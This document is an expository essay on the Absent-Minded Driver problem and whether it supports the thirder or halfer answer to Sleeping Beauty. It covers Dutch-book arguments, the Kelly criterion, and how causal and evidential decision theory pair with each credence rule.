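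Aumann and colleagues also give an example with three exits. Leaving at the first pays 7, at the second 0 and at the third 22, while driving past all three pays 2. The best plan is to leave at the first exit. Continuing with probability 1/2 at each exit is worth only 6.5 in advance, but it also passes the test at an exit, where it is worth 50/7, or about 7.14. Aumann and colleagues hold that the driver should still leave at the first exit, because an absent-minded driver can coordinate his choices only before he sets out. In the LessWrong post *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, dadadarren (2021) finds this ad hoc. Even separate people who had to coordinate might well choose the option that paid them most.

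Gilboa goes further than Aumann and colleagues in separating the two choices. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, he argues that a well-formulated problem never puts two points on the same path into one information set. He replaces the driver with two agents who share the same payoffs, with chance deciding which acts first. If both use the same strategy, each continues with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the agents have another equilibrium, in which one always leaves and the other always continues. The agents then get home half the time, for an average payoff of 2, which the driver cannot achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein also doubt that anyone in the driver's position would think of the problem this way.

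Halpern proposed that a driver who reconsiders his plan should assume he is at the first exit, which sets a = 1 and makes the problem the same as it was in the bar. One possible rationale is that a driver who wants to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity. But Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should draw conclusions from wanting to change his plan but not from being content with it, since a contented driver could easily be at the second exit.

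Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a case in which the driver can change both choices at once. At each exit, a computer program works out the rational strategy, and he can either confirm it or replace the program with one that continues with a probability of his choosing, now and at any later exit. If the program continues with probability 2/3 and he believes that he confirmed it at any earlier exit, he expects to gain by replacing it, even though it seems that he should always confirm a rational program's output. The only program he never has a reason to replace is one that continues with probability 4/9.

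People faced with such a problem tend to depart from their plans. Levati and colleagues had participants make decisions about dozens of road maps. For each decision, participants filled a virtual urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and a computer drew from it. In the planning stage, they chose one urn for both exits on a map. In the action stage, each map appeared twice among many others, and they chose an urn each time without being told which exit it was for. In all four versions of the experiment, participants chose to exit more often in the action stage than they had planned. Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis predicts a shift in this direction, though Aumann and colleagues could regard the extra exits as mistakes.

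Piccione and Rubinstein endorse neither way of reasoning at an exit. They find some intuitive appeal both in treating the driver's choice at the other exit as fixed and in letting the two choices vary together, but think neither is valid in every case. They do accept that a driver who can commit himself in the bar should commit to p = 2/3. After reading all the replies, they wrote that they were still confused about what he should do if he is free to reconsider.

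## Does the driver problem support the answer one third?

Baratgin and Walliser conclude that the driver problem, reinterpreted in their framework, supports Elga's answer of 1/3. Schwarz drew the opposite conclusion in a 2008 draft, arguing that the driver's paradox arises for thirders but not for halfers. They can disagree because the driver, unlike Beauty, has to make a decision, and there is more than one way to base it on his beliefs.

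### Matching the two puzzles

The two puzzles have the same structure if leaving at the first exit corresponds to heads and continuing there corresponds to tails. A driver who leaves at the first exit faces one decision, as Beauty wakes once after heads, and a driver who continues faces two, as Beauty wakes twice after tails. The Tuesday that Beauty sleeps through after heads corresponds to the time when the driver would have reached the second exit but is already in the disastrous area.

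The prior used earlier for Beauty then carries over to the driver. This is a reconstruction, and Baratgin and Walliser's own derivation may differ. Let *g* be the share of the "leaves" probability that goes to the earlier time:

| | Earlier time | Later time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | g(1 − p) | (1 − g)(1 − p) |
| Continues at the first exit | p/2 | p/2 |

When the driver sees an exit, he rules out the top right-hand cell. Conditioning gives his credence that this is the first exit:

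a = (g(1 − p) + p/2) ÷ (g(1 − p) + p).

If g = 1/2, *a* is 1/(1 + p), the value given by counting visits. If g = 1, *a* is 1 − p/2, the value given by dividing up whole journeys. So the two belief rules that Piccione and Rubinstein could not choose between differ in the value of g, as Elga's and Lewis's answers do.

But the driver chooses *p* himself, whereas Beauty has no control over her coin. She can work out her credence before acting on it. The driver can't, because he needs *a* to choose *p*, and *a* depends on *p*. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this violates the assumption in Leonard Savage's standard decision theory that the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does.

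### Betting against a halfer

Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 5 removes this difference, because chance picks the branch and the agent can continue every time. Counting visits gives each of the three decision points a credence of 1/3. Dividing each journey's probability equally among its decision points gives 1/2 to the point on the short branch and 1/4 to each point on the long one, which are Lewis's figures. Three years before Elga's paper, Piccione and Rubinstein also derived the thirds from a prior that gives 1/4 to each combination of branch and time, which is the prior with g = 1/2.

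They then show how a halfer can lose money. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet at every decision point that pays $1.10 on the short branch and costs $1 on the long one. A halfer expects to gain 1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $1 = $0.05 and accepts. But on the long branch she accepts twice and loses $2, so her average loss is $0.45. A thirder expects to lose $0.30 on each bet and refuses.

The halfer can reply that she is mistaken about the bet, not the branch. If she accepts at this point, she will accept at the other one too, so accepting costs her $2 on the long branch. The expected value of accepting is then 1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $2 = −$0.45, so she refuses without changing her beliefs.

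This reply uses *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what the agent should expect if she performs it, including what the act indicates about her other choices. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act only by what it causes. Under this theory, she should treat her choice at the other point as fixed, and the bet then looks worth $0.05.

A thirder who reasons evidentially makes the opposite mistake, because she counts the second visit twice, in her beliefs and in her payoffs. If the prize were $2.50, accepting every time would gain $0.25 on average, but she would value accepting at 1/3 × $2.50 − 2/3 × $2 = −$0.50 and refuse.

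The same issue affects the best-known betting argument against halfers, a *Dutch book* by Christopher Hitchcock. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. In the version described in *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz 2025), Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins slightly more than $15 if the coin lands tails and loses $15 if it lands heads. At each waking, she is offered a bet that wins slightly more than $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer accepts every bet and loses about $5 either way, because after tails she loses the waking bet twice. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) recounts Draper and Pust's objection that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory would foresee the loss and refuse the waking bet.

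Draper and Pust proposed a different Dutch book, in which someone tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering her the second bet. Suppose that on Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $13 on tails and loses $12 on heads. On Monday, a Lewisian halfer, whose credence in heads is now 2/3, would accept a bet that wins $9 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Over the two bets, she loses $3 on heads and $2 on tails. She makes each bet only once, so evidential reasoning doesn't help her avoid the loss. A double halfer would refuse the Monday bet, so this argument counts against Lewis's position but not against a credence of 1/2 on waking.

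Abramowitz objects to Hitchcock's argument for another reason, which is that it assumes Beauty should maximise her expected winnings. If she could stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds, that goal would have her stake everything every time, and over repeated experiments she would certainly go bankrupt. Abramowitz instead has her maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. Let *b* be the fraction she stakes on tails at each waking. On Sunday she would want to maximise

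1/2 × log(1 − b) + log(1 + b).

A thirder who has just woken maximises

1/3 × log(1 − b) + 2/3 × log(1 + b),

which is two-thirds of the same quantity. Both give b = 1/3, so she has no reason to change her plan. Abramowitz proves that no Dutch book works against a thirder who accepts only bets that increase this growth rate, and constructs one that works against a halfer.

But Abramowitz's halfer still evaluates one waking bet at a time. If she recognised that after tails she would stake the same fraction twice, her calculation would be the same as Sunday's, and she would also stake 1/3. The Kelly criterion changes Beauty's goal in betting, but an evidential halfer can adopt it as easily as a causal thirder can.

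*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) raises a broader doubt about inferring *de se* beliefs (beliefs about oneself and one's position) from profitable behaviour. A halfer might deny that Beauty, once awake, should still care about maximising the payout she expected on Sunday. Imagining a Beauty who cares only about the present moment could avoid this problem, but may offer little insight beyond the original puzzle.

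### Should the best plan survive?

Thirders can draw a different argument from the driver problem, one that doesn't involve bets. The driver knows in the bar that p = 2/3 is his best plan and that he will reach an exit. It seems reasonable that correct beliefs should not make him abandon the plan when he gets there.

If the driver chooses for the present exit alone, thirder beliefs pass this test. Halfer beliefs fail it, because they make continuing worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he would continue for certain. If he did that at both exits, he would always reach the motel and get a payoff of 1. This is probably the best argument from the driver problem for Elga's answer. Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that Z-consistent beliefs fail the test, but they did not reject those beliefs because of it.

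In a 2008 draft, Schwarz questions the calculation itself. A halfer's credences about whole journeys should match the chances the halfer calculated in the bar. With p = 2/3, the halfer gives 1/3 to being at the first exit and about to leave, 1/3 to being there and about to continue, and 1/3 to being at the second exit. The first case pays 0. In the other two he can expect 2, because he either will reach the second exit or is already there. His overall expectation is 4/3, as it was in the bar.

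The same holds for any *p* that he uses at both exits. The disastrous area, home and the motel keep their probabilities of 1 − p, p(1 − p) and p², so his expected payoff is still p(4 − 3p) and 2/3 is still the best choice. But the thirder's valuation of a fair coin rises from 5/4 in the bar to at least 3/2 at an exit, so Schwarz suggests that someone could profit by buying his coin before the trip and selling it back to him on the road.

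To get back to 2/3, the halfer must change both his credence about where he is and his credence about what he will do at the first exit. Gerville-Réache calculates that if the halfer sets *a* to 1 − p/2 but still assumes that he will continue with probability *p* if he is at the first exit, the best *p* is about 0.58.

That second change is hard to accept. Suppose a passer-by tells the driver that he is at the first exit. Ruling out the second exit leaves him with credence 1/2 in leaving and 1/2 in continuing, although the device he is about to use makes him leave with probability 1/3. If the device were a fair coin, his credence in leaving would be 2/3. This is the same as Lewis's 2/3, an unequal credence about a fair coin that has not been tossed. A double halfer could avoid this result by using imaging, which moves the credence in the second exit to "first exit, and about to continue".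 The driver's credence in leaving would then match the device's probability.

### Pairing beliefs with a decision theory

Schwarz's solution assumes that the driver's choices at the two exits vary together, whereas the thirder's test treats the other choice as fixed. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, extend both approaches to any problem in which a single agent forgets. They combine the rule of counting visits, which they call *generalized thirding*, with causal decision theory, and the rule of dividing up whole journeys, which they call *generalized double halving*, with evidential decision theory. They show that a plan which is best in advance passes both tests.

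For the driver, the four possible combinations give these results:

| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder beliefs | p = 2/3, worth 8/5 at an exit | p ≈ 0.53, worth about 1.67 |
| Halfer beliefs | no stable choice | p = 2/3, worth 4/3 |

Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, explains why a causal halfer cannot settle on a plan. He simplifies the payoffs so that getting home is worth 1 and everything else 0, which makes tossing a fair coin the best plan in the bar. Once a causal halfer has decided to toss the coin, he expects to do better by continuing without a toss. Once he has decided to continue, he expects to do better with any other choice. With the original payoffs, according to Schwarz's draft, the causal halfer prefers to continue for certain if he expects to use a *p* below about 0.74, and to leave for certain if he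 expects to use a higher one.

So the driver can keep to his best plan if he is a thirder who uses causal decision theory or a halfer who uses evidential decision theory. The argument for 1/3 therefore works only if there is already good reason to prefer causal decision theory, since someone who prefers evidential decision theory can use the same test to argue for 1/2. In the later *Synthese* article, Schwarz also finds that the solution depends on both the choice between 1/3 and 1/2 and the choice of decision theory.

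One possible tiebreaker is which combination follows the best plan more reliably. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every plan that passes the evidential double-halving test also passes the causal thirding test, but some plans pass only the latter. In one of their examples, the agent can earn 5 only by choosing "left" and then "right" at two points she cannot tell apart. If her plan is to choose a third action that earns nothing, a causal thirder sees no reason to change it, because changing her choice at only one point never earns the 5. An evidential double halfer would switch to randomising equally between left and right, which earns 5/4 on average.

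The same thing happens in Aumann and colleagues' problem with three exits, where continuing with probability 1/2 passes the causal thirder's test despite being worse than leaving at once. An evidential double halfer would reject that plan, but thirders need an additional principle to do so, such as the rule that the driver coordinates his choices before setting out. So if we judge beliefs by whether they lead the driver to follow the best plan, the evidential halfer does at least as well as the causal thirder.

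The evidential approach also gives a simple answer when the driver cannot randomise. As Milano and Perea explain in their account of Schwarz's article, an evidential driver should continue, whereas a causal driver finds each option less attractive the more he expects to choose it. However, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* argues that variants of Sleeping Beauty may help decide between the two decision theories. If those variants favoured the causal theory, they could also make the betting arguments against halfers decisive.

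### Is reaching an exit news?

Much of the literature on the driver problem assumes that the driver learns nothing when he reaches an exit. Milano and Perea reject this assumption and offer two models in which he learns something.

In the first model, the driver is unsure whether he will be absent-minded at the first exit, at the second, at both or at neither. Wherever he is absent-minded, he drives on automatically. If he notices an exit, he learns that he is not absent-minded at both. If he were, he would end up at the motel whatever he had planned, so ruling this out does not change which plan is better. The conflict disappears, but only because the story has changed. The model has no bearing on what Beauty should believe.

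Their second model keeps the original story and resembles the table of four possibilities above. When the driver sees an exit, he learns that he is not already in the disastrous area. Milano and Perea divide each journey's probability equally between the two times, which amounts to setting g = 1/2, and then condition on what he has learned. The driver chooses *p* assuming that it applies at both exits, and the best value is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. This is the evidential thirder's answer, although Milano and Perea say that their solution does not depend on evidential decision theory. They see no inconsistency in the change from 2/3 because they regard it as a rational response to evidence.

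If they set their counterpart of *g* to 1, the best value returns to 2/3. The driver then gave zero probability to being in the disastrous area at the later time, so he learns nothing from reaching an exit. In this model, Lewis's value of the parameter is the one that preserves the best plan.

Milano and Perea reject that value because it exposes the driver to a sure loss. Let *q* be his credence, at an exit, that he will end up at home or the motel. In the bar, the probability of this is *p*. Suppose that someone offers him one bet in the bar and another at every exit he reaches. Milano and Perea prove that he can avoid a guaranteed loss only if

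q/(1 − q) = 2p/(1 − p).

The factor of 2 arises because a driver who gets past the first exit receives the second bet twice. If p = 2/3, *q* must be 4/5, but a halfer keeps it at 2/3. Their proof gives two bets that exploit this difference. In the bar, he gains $2 if he ends up at home or the motel and loses $3.50 otherwise. At each exit, he loses $1.25 if he ends up at home or the motel and gains $3 otherwise. A halfer expects to gain about $0.17 from each bet, but together they cost him $0.50 wherever he ends up.

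The driver who follows Milano and Perea avoids this loss but earns less per trip, about 1.28 with p = 0.53, compared with 1.33 for the plan he made in the bar. Milano and Perea accept that he would choose 2/3 if he had to decide in advance and could not change his mind. They deny that he can rationally commit to it when he is free to choose later, because he would regret the commitment when he reached an exit.

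Their argument also treats betting and driving differently. When the driver considers a bet, they have him count only the present one, because he has no immediate control over what he accepts at the other exit. When he chooses *p*, they let his choice apply at both exits. A halfer who let his betting choice apply at both exits too would value the exit bet at 1/3 × $3 − 2/3 × $2.50, or about −$0.67, and refuse it. If a thirder treated his driving choices at the two exits as separate, he would have no reason to switch from *p* = 2/3 to 0.53.
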